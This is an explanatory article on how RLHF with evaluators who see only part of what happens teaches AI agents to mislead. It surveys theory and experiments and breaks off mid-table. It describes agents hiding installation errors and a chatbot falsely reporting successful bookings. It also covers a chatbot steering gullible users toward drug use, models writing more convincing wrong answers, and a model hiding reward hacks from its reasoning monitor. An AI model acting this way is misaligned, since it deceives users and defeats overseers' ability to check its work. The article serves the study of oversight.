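The agent may also avoid a good option because it looks like a terrible one to the evaluator. Suppose a cooking robot can serve wild mushrooms worth 10, but the evaluator can't tell them from a poisonous species worth −100. An evaluator who thinks each is equally likely values the dish at −45, so the robot would do better in training by serving potatoes worth 5. Switching to potatoes meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator no longer underrates the dish but the dinner is worse. The name fits poorly,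 though, since the robot isn't justifying anything.

Lang and colleagues use examples of this kind to distinguish misleading behavior from suboptimal behavior. If the evaluator slightly underrates the potatoes too, the robot's choice is better than it looks but still not the best. An agent's choice can also look better than it is and still be the best available. An audit that measured only how much evaluators overrate an AI would therefore miss some failures and raise some false alarms.

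### Which assumptions matter

RLHF learns the observation return exactly only if each state always produces the same observation. Suppose a trajectory looks worth 4 half the time and 0 half the time, and the evaluator compares it with one that always looks worth 0. With β = 1, they pick the first trajectory 98% of the time when it looks worth 4 and 50% when it looks worth 0, or 74% overall. The standard formula converts 74% into a difference of about 1.05, although the average difference is 2. With noisy observations, RLHF may therefore not pick the policy with the highest apparent value. The rest of the proof still holds, so a trained policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse must show at least one of the two failures.

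Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational, although real people don't calculate expected returns over every possible trajectory. They call the assumption optimistic because it makes the feedback unusually informative, and they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their analysis.

When the evaluator sees only part of what the agent does, no way of answering comparisons will always lead the agent to the best behaviour. Imagine an agent that can repair a program properly, cover up the fault with a quick patch, or crash the program on purpose. The proper repair may be easily the best option, but the evaluator sees only the screen. The repair and the patch leave the same working screen, except that the repair occasionally ends in a crash. If the evaluator's answers favour the working screen, the patch scores best because it never crashes. If they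 favour the crash, crashing the program every time scores best. If they are indifferent, the agent has no reason to prefer the repair.

The learner here can give any trajectory any return, whereas many reward models score each state and add up the scores. Emmons suggested to Filan that scoring states might help somewhat, because an AI that worked out which states people value could produce those states without extra effort to display them. But the simulated reward models in the installation examples scored individual states, and the agents still hid errors and produced needless logs, so scoring states is not a dependable remedy.

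The argument also holds when the AI isn't trained against a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to standard RLHF, adjusts the AI directly to fit people's comparisons. DPO still has an implicit reward function that fits these comparisons as well as possible. Lang and colleagues conclude that this function matches the observation return when the comparisons come from partial observations.

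The model assumes that the AI affects the evaluator's observations only through the state of the world. This leaves out an AI that tells the evaluator what happened, such as a financial assistant that reports gains on investments that are losing money. Such an AI could influence the evaluator's beliefs more directly, so the analysis probably understates how much an AI can mislead the evaluator.

*RLHS* (2025) objects to the assumption that all the value lies within the trajectory being judged, because it ignores what users do afterwards. For example, a user who wrongly believes that NumPy is installed may promise a colleague results by the evening. A longer trajectory could include the broken promise, but an evaluator who gives feedback right after the attempted installation would still have to predict it.

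### An evaluator who knows the policy

In this model, the evaluator's beliefs depend on what they see, but not on which policy produced it. The model's results depend largely on this assumption. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator instead knows the AI's policy, understands the environment and updates by Bayes' rule, the apparent value of every policy equals its true value.

In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, an evaluator who knows that the agent always tries and always hides errors will treat a log showing only the drivers as a certain failure. They value that log at −5 and a success at 11, which average to the policy's true value of 3. An evaluator who knows that the agent never tries CUDA will value the same log at 1, which is also correct. Showing errors is still worth 3.5, so it has the highest value of the three policies.

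This is because a perfect reasoner's errors cancel out. After seeing a log, they estimate the return as the average, under the policy they know, over the trajectories that lead to that log. Averaging these estimates over all the logs gives the policy's true value. An evaluator who knew the policy this well could calculate its value without seeing any logs, so they would have little need to judge the AI by them.

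Standard RLHF cannot take this knowledge into account, because its reward model gives each trajectory a single score. The same log is worth −5 under one policy and 1 under another.

Evaluators can be right on average about the training data and still teach the agent to hide failures. Suppose half of the training logs that mention only the drivers conceal failures. A suspicion of 0.5 is then accurate, but it is well below the threshold of 5/6, so the agent learns to hide every failure. After training, all such logs conceal failures, and a suspicion of 0.5 is too low. Better reasoning also can't replace missing evidence. As Emmons told Filan, even a person with perfectly calibrated beliefs can't give good feedback on what a robot does in a room without a camera.

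### Whether suspicion would help

Evaluators who find out that an agent has been hiding failures will presumably trust it less. The table below shows how the agent's behaviour changes if it then trains on their new feedback, again with r = 1. The true value of each choice is in brackets, and the NumPy row leaves out the value of Python.

| Task | Trusting evaluator | Suspicious evaluator | Best choice |
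|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | Hide errors (3) | Show errors (3.5) | Show errors (3.5) |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | Hide errors (−3.4) | Show errors (−2.5) | Don't try (1) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | Don't try (0) | Long log (1.5) | Silent installation (2) |

A suspicious evaluator improves the result in all three cases but produces the best choice only in the first. In the other two, the best behaviour sometimes leaves a log that a suspicious evaluator penalises the agent for.

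Evaluators are also likely to become suspicious late. With r = 1, they must believe that more than five in six of the ambiguous CUDA logs conceal a failure. If they form that belief from experience, hiding must already be very common.

Once evaluators become suspicious, they may stay that way, because an agent that always tries CUDA and shows errors never produces the ambiguous log that could show them whether their suspicion is still justified. This lasting suspicion is useful in the first case, but in the second it keeps the agent making attempts that usually fail, because evaluators never see an honest agent stop after the drivers. New, more trusting evaluators could lead the agent to hide errors again.

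Filan describes this as an equilibrium problem in which the evaluator's beliefs shape the AI, and the AI's behaviour determines whether those beliefs are right. He suggests that an evaluator who thinks an AI is 80% likely to deceive them will get one that overjustifies, while an evaluator who thinks the chance is 1% will get one that deceives. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered how an evaluator might choose their beliefs strategically to get better behaviour, but had not analysed how training would reach a good equilibrium.

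Changing the evaluator's beliefs wouldn't solve the cooking robot's problem, because a suspicious evaluator gets potatoes and a trusting one scores poisonous mushrooms as highly as good ones. The evaluator needs some way to tell the mushrooms apart. Emmons suggests building tools that let people check what an agent did, though these cost developers money and take up evaluators' time. For the CUDA installation, a record of every attempt and its result would be enough, provided the agent couldn't suppress it. The evaluator would no longer mistake a hidden failure for a decision to stop, and the agent would gain nothing by discarding the error message.

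## Experiments that vary what the evaluator can see

An early example of an AI exploiting its evaluators' limited view comes from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene as visual cues.

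On a flat video, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around a ball. The evaluators approved of what they saw, so training favoured a policy they overrated, which fits the definition of deceptive inflation. But this is an anecdote, with no count of how often the evaluators were wrong with and without the lines. Later experiments with language models have better numbers, although some limit the evaluators' time rather than what they can see.

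### Enough evidence, too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students who knew Python for the second. They paid more for correct judgements and didn't tell the evaluators which version of the model they were judging.

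For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to general chatbot preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and the other to people's judgements of this kind of argument. In all three setups, RLHF raised the evaluators' approval but barely changed how often the model was correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
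|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. On the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the original model's program failed the evaluator's tests. The trained model's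 code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

The evaluators did not put less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The problem also did not come from reinforcement learning itself, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

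The people with the three-minute and ten-minute limits tested the models but didn't supply the feedback that trained them. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people with no time limit. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its results correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's. The researchers had therefore deliberately chosen a reward that would miss some errors, but the model's programs also passed tests that weren't used in training.

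All these evaluators could see the passage or the code. More time would have helped them, since the correct answers came from people who read the same passages without a time limit. The people watching the robot hand would not have benefited from more time, because replaying the clip would not have shown them what was behind the hand.

Lang and colleagues' model can treat an evaluator who never reaches page nine much like one who never received it, because both have to guess what is on it. But a hurried reader may need more time or a tool that finds the relevant paragraph, while someone with a blocked view needs another camera. The AI also has more influence over a hurried reader, since it can write code that takes too long to check.

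### Users who cannot see the tool calls

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a case in which users can't see what happened. A user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees the conversation but not the tool call, then gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

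The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. They trained it on the positive and negative ratings, collected new conversations with the resulting model, and repeated the process. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over the course of training, the chatbot learned three ways to avoid mentioning it:

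- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- It carried on as if it had never called the tool, and asked for more details.

The first of these resembles hiding a failed CUDA installation. The second is harder to catch, because a user who decides to stay at home never finds out that the booking failed.

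This experiment shows that feedback from users with a partial view can teach a safety-trained chatbot to lie within a few rounds of training. It doesn't show how much a better view would help, because no group of users could see the tool calls. The users' dislike of bad news was also a product of the simulation. Real people might be more forgiving of a chatbot that admits an error, particularly if a hidden error has recently harmed them.

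Another experiment involved a weakness that only some users have. Users told a chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and gullible users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily have missed this behaviour. In the booking tool experiment, none of the users could see the error, so the chatbot did not have to pick out particular ones.

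Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter, now another evaluator with a limited view, missed.

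### Feedback before and after the outcome

Evaluators can't see outcomes that haven't happened yet. A shopper who has just asked a sales chatbot about a television can say whether the advice sounded good, but not whether the television will suit them. Liang and colleagues, in *RLHS*, argue that feedback at this point rewards a chatbot for raising the shopper's expectations. They distinguish a conversation's foresight value, the return the person predicts when it ends, from its hindsight value, which takes the outcome into account. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the person believes.

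In the simulated shop, a customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product that doesn't meet their requirement gets −1. If the product does meet it, the customer's utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so the maximum is 1.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest chatbot says that a certain model has 8K. If the customer thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true and that no suitable television is cheaper, their expected utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. With β = 1, a customer who compares the two conversations right away will pick the dishonest one 65% of the time. If they compare them after the television arrives and turns out not to be 8K, the dishonest conversation has a utility of −1,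 and they will pick it 27% of the time.

Developers could wait for real outcomes before asking for feedback, but this would be slow and would expose people to the consequences of bad advice. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), has four steps:

1. The customer, real or simulated, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
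2. A language model acting as a simulator of the world works out what happens next, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. The chatbot trains on these judgements, as in ordinary RLHF.

The simulator has to work out the facts without relying on what the chatbot said, for example by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. It can still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by being more persuasive, which removes the incentive to persuade. The feedback still depends on the simulator being reasonably accurate. Suppose it wrongly reports an 8K screen 20% of the time. The false promise then earns an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. If the simulator made this mistake more than half the time, the false promise would again earn more than honesty.

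Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns only some of what happened, much as a real customer would. For example, they might find out that their television is 8K but not that a cheaper one was too. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator learns everything about the outcome.

The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model, as the chatbot, with a much larger model playing both the customers and the simulator. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together but a gap remained, which oracle hindsight closed. Training a different model to recommend restaurants and university courses produced the same contrast between immediate and hindsight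 feedback.

They then recruited 200 people to use one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

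| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots about equally satisfying at the end of the conversation, even though one of them left the average customer worse off than buying nothing would have. A company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, the ratings were significantly correlated with customers' true utility, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

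This is the most direct evidence that changing when evaluators give feedback, and what they know by then, changes what an AI learns. However, a language model gave the training feedback, and people only tested the results. The 200 participants also shared ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, so the study covered few conversations. The differences in those scenarios were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but testing more scenarios would better show how far the result extends.

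The training also affected how the chatbots performed on tasks other than selling televisions. On a test of factual question answering, the version trained with hindsight scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the original model and 0.38 for the version trained on immediate feedback. On a sycophancy test, the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

Partial hindsight can also fail to reveal bad advice. In the user study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would have looked as good afterwards as it did at the time. The booking chatbot that discouraged travel could also go undetected with this kind of feedback. Oracle hindsight would expose it, but outside a simulation, few people learn how a trip they didn't take would have gone. Liang and colleagues add that a single simulated outcome may not be enough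 when consequences unfold over many stages.

### When the extra evidence is the AI's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it seems to let evaluators see more with little extra effort, because when a model plans to cheat on a task, its reasoning often includes the plan. But the model itself produces this evidence, and training can change it.

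In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the intended task, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the safety of Gemini 4 Argon.

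If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, hacking grew by about a quarter, though someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought it had more than halved. For every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the amount of hack-related wording stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop. This is only one pair of small runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

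This was feedback based on a partial view. The model was penalized only for hacks it mentioned in its reasoning, so it could avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by not mentioning it. The model's reasoning played the same role as the log that the software agent learned to control by discarding error messages.

The chatbot in RLHS can't rewrite the outcomes that evaluators see, and adding white lines to the robot's scene gave evaluators evidence that the hand couldn't easily fake. Developers can use a model's written reasoning more safely if they read it without rewarding or punishing its contents. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warn that monitoring misses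 some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile. They urge developers to consider how their decisions affect that opportunity.

A model's written reasoning can be unreliable even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots without written reasoning, then gave them a private space to think, and found that their reasoning had become distorted towards justifying whatever training had rewarded. Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning shows. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at this, but nobody knew that at its release because the relevant test didn't yet exist.

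### Paying for a few complete checks

An evaluator could often see everything that matters if someone paid for it. For example, an engineer could inspect the machine after each attempt to install CUDA, but checking thousands of attempts would cost too much. A natural compromise is to combine many cheap judgements with a few costly ones.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a labelling budget between cheap labels and accurate ones. Depending on the budget, the best choice can be many cheap labels, a few accurate ones or a mixture. The paper's models learned to classify text, so they could not influence what a labeller saw. An AI agent trained on human feedback can, which makes the costly, accurate labels more valuable but also harder to use well.

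Pooling the two kinds of feedback works badly. In the CUDA example, evaluators who see only the log prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 88% of the time, while fully informed evaluators would do so only 27% of the time. If fully informed evaluators make 10% of the comparisons and the AI treats all comparisons alike, the pooled feedback still favors the hidden failure 82% of the time. It favors the visible failure more often only when fully informed evaluators make more than about 62% of the comparisons.

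The AI has to know which judgements deserve more weight. It could use the judgements that are easy to collect to learn what people generally care about, then use the ones that are harder to collect to correct its estimates where the two disagree. This works only if the harder-to-collect judgements cover the right cases. If the engineer inspects only successful installations, their judgements will agree with everyone else's and won't correct the AI's estimates.

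A developer could also use the checks as a deterrent. Suppose the agent scores −4 for showing a failure and −2 for hiding one that nobody inspects. If an inspector scores a hidden failure at its true value of −5, hiding pays on average unless inspectors check more than two thirds of the runs. To deter hiding with checks on only one run in twenty, they would have to score a discovered failure below −42:

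0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−42) = −4.

This score now works only as a penalty and no longer represents how much the user minds a hidden failure. It could do harm if an inspector mistook an honest accident for concealment.

Both uses of the checks assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone will inspect its work. But an agent might learn to recognise inspections from clues as small as those the chatbot used to recognise 2% of its users. *Why do models task game*, an analysis published on the AI Alignment Forum, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game its tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. A developer would therefore want to choose runs for inspection at random, after the work is finished, when the agent can no longer adapt to the choice.

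### Asking the AI what it knows

The easiest way to find out whether CUDA failed might be to ask the agent, which saw the error message. But it is hard to train the agent to answer honestly about things the evaluator can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault's defences to protect a diamond, and people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The people would still see a diamond, even though the AI may have worked out what happened.

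The researchers consider training a "reporter", a component that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they are confident of the answer, but at least two very different reporters could do well on those cases. One translates what the AI knows into plain language, while the other answers with what it predicts a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers agree whenever the camera feed is reliable and differ when the camera feed is misleading.

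More training data of the same kind doesn't help, and mistakes in the data make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and mislabel ten because the camera image is misleading. A reporter that answers truthfully will contradict those ten labels, but one that predicts what people believe can match all 10,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the reporter that predicts beliefs over the truthful one.

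Labels that take more work to produce help somewhat. If investigators visit the vault and correct those ten labels, a reporter that predicts the beliefs of someone watching the camera will make ten errors. But a reporter that predicts what the investigators would believe still fits every label, and it will mislead people whenever a thief is clever enough to fool the investigators too. Each improvement in the labels reduces the number of cases in which an answer that satisfies the evaluator is false, but training still doesn't favor true answers in the cases that remain.

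A developer might instead favour the simpler reporter, but this could fail because an advanced AI might represent the world in terms very unlike ours, and translating them could be more complex than predicting what a person will think. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a training method that would work even in such cases. A method that fell short of this demanding standard might still work on many real systems.

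Wen and colleagues ran a related test on their programming model, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to look for signs that a program was wrong. The technique had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the model that had learned to mislead people through RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. The model might have represented the faults in its programs in a form the probe couldn't read. Or it might have learned to write code that tends to pass simple tests without representing anywhere that a particular program was wrong, in which case even a perfect reporter would have had nothing to reveal.

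Work in 2026 has also tested whether training makes a model care more about pleasing its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The experimenters took copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each copy on invented documents describing what its grader and some other authority, such as its users or the law, each favoured. They then measured how each copy's preferences shifted. If a model has come to care about its reward, its preferences should move towards the grader's.

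This approach addresses part of the vault problem by creating cases in which pleasing the grader and serving someone else require different behaviour. vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning may not push every model towards pleasing its grader. The test measures a general tendency, so a model could pass it and still give a false answer about the diamond.

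## Correcting feedback with a model of the evaluator's beliefs

Developers who can't show evaluators everything can still try to interpret their feedback better. The people who approved of the simulated robot hand thought it was holding the ball. A learning system that accounted for this mistaken belief could reward the hand for grasping the ball rather than only appearing to.

Lang and colleagues ask how much this kind of correction could achieve in the best case. They again assume unlimited feedback from a Boltzmann-rational evaluator, but now the learner also knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation.

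### The belief matrix

The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix, B, with a row for everything the evaluator might see and a column for every possible trajectory. Each row lists the probabilities that the evaluator gives to the trajectories after seeing that observation. Suppose an evaluator of the CUDA installation splits their belief evenly whenever a log has two explanations. Leaving out runs in which the agent skips the drivers, the matrix is:

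| Log | Stopped after the drivers | CUDA failed, error hidden | CUDA failed, error shown | CUDA installed, errors hidden | CUDA installed, errors shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers, CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both installed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true returns of the five trajectories are 1, −5, −4, 11 and 11. Multiplying B by this list gives the returns the evaluator expects from the three logs: −2, −4 and 11.

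A belief-aware learner does the same calculation during training. Its reward model scores every trajectory, averages the scores using B, and predicts the evaluator's choice between observations o and o′ from the averages:

P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))).

The learner adjusts the scores until these predictions match the evaluator's choices. Approval therefore raises the scores of the trajectories the evaluator believed might have happened, regardless of which one did.

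Some changes to the scores leave every prediction the same. If the learner raises the score for stopping by 3 and lowers the score for a hidden failure by 3, the average for the top row is still −2. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes that average to zero under every row of B.

The learner can rule out some of these changes because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, and a state has the same reward in every trajectory that passes through it. The map Γ adds up state rewards into returns, and its image, im Γ, is the set of all return functions that some choice of state rewards could produce.

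Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines the return function up to an added constant and an element of the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ, which is the set of changes in both the kernel of B and the image of Γ. If the only such change is zero, the return function is identifiable up to the constant. Otherwise, several return functions that differ by more than a constant would produce the same feedback, and no learning algorithm could choose between them without a further assumption.

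This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when the evaluator sees everything, which never affects the choice of policy. A change in ker B ∩ im Γ makes some trajectories better relative to others, so it can change which policy is best.

### Which logs the learner can decode

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The kernel contains changes that raise the value of a silent installation and lower the value of no attempt, or the reverse, since both leave the same log, but the learner can rule them out using other runs. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that tries NumPy without Python and visibly fails scores −1, so a visible failure lowers the score by 1. The learner can find the value of installing Python and stopping by adding this 1 back to the score for installing Python and then visibly failing at NumPy. If the evaluator's trust is 0.9, they value the ambiguous log at 4.5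 more than installing Python and stopping. The learner divides 4.5 by 0.9 and correctly infers that a silent NumPy installation is worth 5.

The CUDA example still has a dangerous ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of these two outcomes. Values of 12 with errors hidden and 10 with errors shown fit the feedback as well as 11 and 11. If CUDA installs half the time, using 12 and 10 instead of 11 and 11 makes hiding errors look worth 3.5 and showing them worth 3, so the agent hides them.

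The learner also can't distinguish a hidden failure from a decision to stop. The method that worked for NumPy needs a run that reveals the penalty for a hidden failure, but an agent that skips the drivers and hides its failure leaves an empty log, as does an agent that does nothing. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and a log that includes the drivers, so the second log adds no information. If the suspicion were 0.3 for the empty log and 0.5 for the other, the learner would have two different equations and could solve them for the penalty.

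Feedback can be easier to correct when the evaluator's view is noisy than when part of it is blocked. If each trajectory always produces the same observation and two trajectories look alike, ker B contains nonzero changes to the return function, and only the structure of the rewards can rule them out. With random noise, ker B can contain only zero. Lang and colleagues prove that if the noise is invertible and the evaluator is a Bayesian reasoner who gives every trajectory a nonzero probability, the feedback determines the return function, even if the learner doesn't know which noisy observation the evaluator received each time.

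It isn't enough for each trajectory to produce a different pattern of readings. In one counterexample, three outcomes produce three possible readings with these probabilities:

- Outcome 1: 1/2, 1/4, 1/4
- Outcome 2: 1/4, 1/2, 1/4
- Outcome 3: 3/8, 3/8, 1/4

Someone who took enough readings could tell the three outcomes apart. But the pattern of readings for outcome 3 is the average of the patterns for outcomes 1 and 2. So if the evaluator starts out thinking all three outcomes are equally likely, the feedback after a single reading stays the same when the values of outcomes 1 and 2 rise by 1 and the value of outcome 3 falls by 2.

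### Four simulated corrections

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on the installation examples with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, fitted a reward for each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards. They compared the result with standard RLHF on the same feedback.

| Task | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
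|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | Suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | Suspicion 0.9 | Show errors | Don't try | Don't try |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | Trust 0.9 | Don't try | Silent installation | Silent installation |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | Trust 0.1 | Long log | Silent installation | Silent installation |

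Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. The two NumPy results follow from the theorem. In the second CUDA case, the theorem predicts that ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck. All ten training runs gave the same policy, so the luck was in which of the equally well-fitting return functions the training procedure settled on.

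A different procedure could have produced a harmful return function. With a suspicion of 0.9, the evaluator values the ambiguous log at −4.4. A return function that gives −17 to stopping and −3 to a hidden failure has the same average. An agent trained on it would try CUDA and hide the errors, for a true return of −3.4, whereas standard RLHF produces the open attempt, which is worth −2.5. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF. Correctly modelling the evaluator therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. A developer would also need a way to choose a safe return function among those that fit, or an agent that acts cautiously when those functions conflict.

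### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

In practice the learner would know B only approximately, and an error in B can change which policy it chooses. In the NumPy example, if the evaluator's trust is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.8, it values a silent installation at 4.5/0.8, or about 5.6 instead of 5, and still chooses the right policy. If the trust is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, it values the silent installation at 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The long log, which the learner correctly values at 4 for a success, now looks better, so the agent goes back to producing it. An assumed trust of 0.13 would be enough to cause this mistake.

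Lang and colleagues prove a general limit on such errors when the ambiguity is zero. Let G be the true return function, G̃ the one the learner infers, and ρ a limit on the size of the error in B. Let σ and Y be the smallest and largest factors by which B scales the length of a possible return function. For small enough ρ,

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · (Y/σ²) · (12Y²/σ² + 1),

where ‖G‖ is the length of G as a list of numbers. The same limit applies to the error in the expected return of any policy.

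The error shrinks to zero as ρ does, but its upper bound depends heavily on σ, which is small when the evaluator's expectations barely respond to some difference between return functions. If σ and Y are both 1, the error is at most 13ρ times the size of G. If σ is 0.1 and Y is 1, the bound rises to about 120,000ρ times the size of G, and the theorem applies only when ρ is at most about 0.0025. The real error may be far below this worst case, but the bound guarantees little for evaluators who hardly consider what really happened.

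The learner also may not notice that its assumptions are wrong. For example, all the NumPy feedback fits a trust of 0.2 and a silent installation worth 2.5 just as well as it fits a trust of 0.1 and an installation worth 5. The two umbrella carriers posed the same problem.

### From trajectories to features

A matrix with a column for every trajectory is manageable when an agent has only a few possible trajectories. But nobody assigns a probability to everything an agent might have done in an hour of browsing and programming. An evaluator is more likely to believe that the code works, looks simple and has no security holes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré therefore replace beliefs about trajectories with beliefs about features like these.

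Each trajectory has some amount of each feature, and the evaluator places a value on each feature. The return of a trajectory is

return = sum over features of (true strength × value),

but the evaluator's feedback is

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × value).

A human belief model consists of a set of features, their true strengths in each trajectory, the strengths the evaluator believes they have in each observation, and any known restrictions on how much the evaluator values each feature. The learner knows all this and has to infer the values. Lang and Forré call the model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the return function. This holds whenever the true feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the feature strengths the evaluator believed were present in the examples they judged.

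Their simplest example is about writing stories for a child called Alice. She cares about four features and rates four stories, and in this example she perceives the features correctly.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
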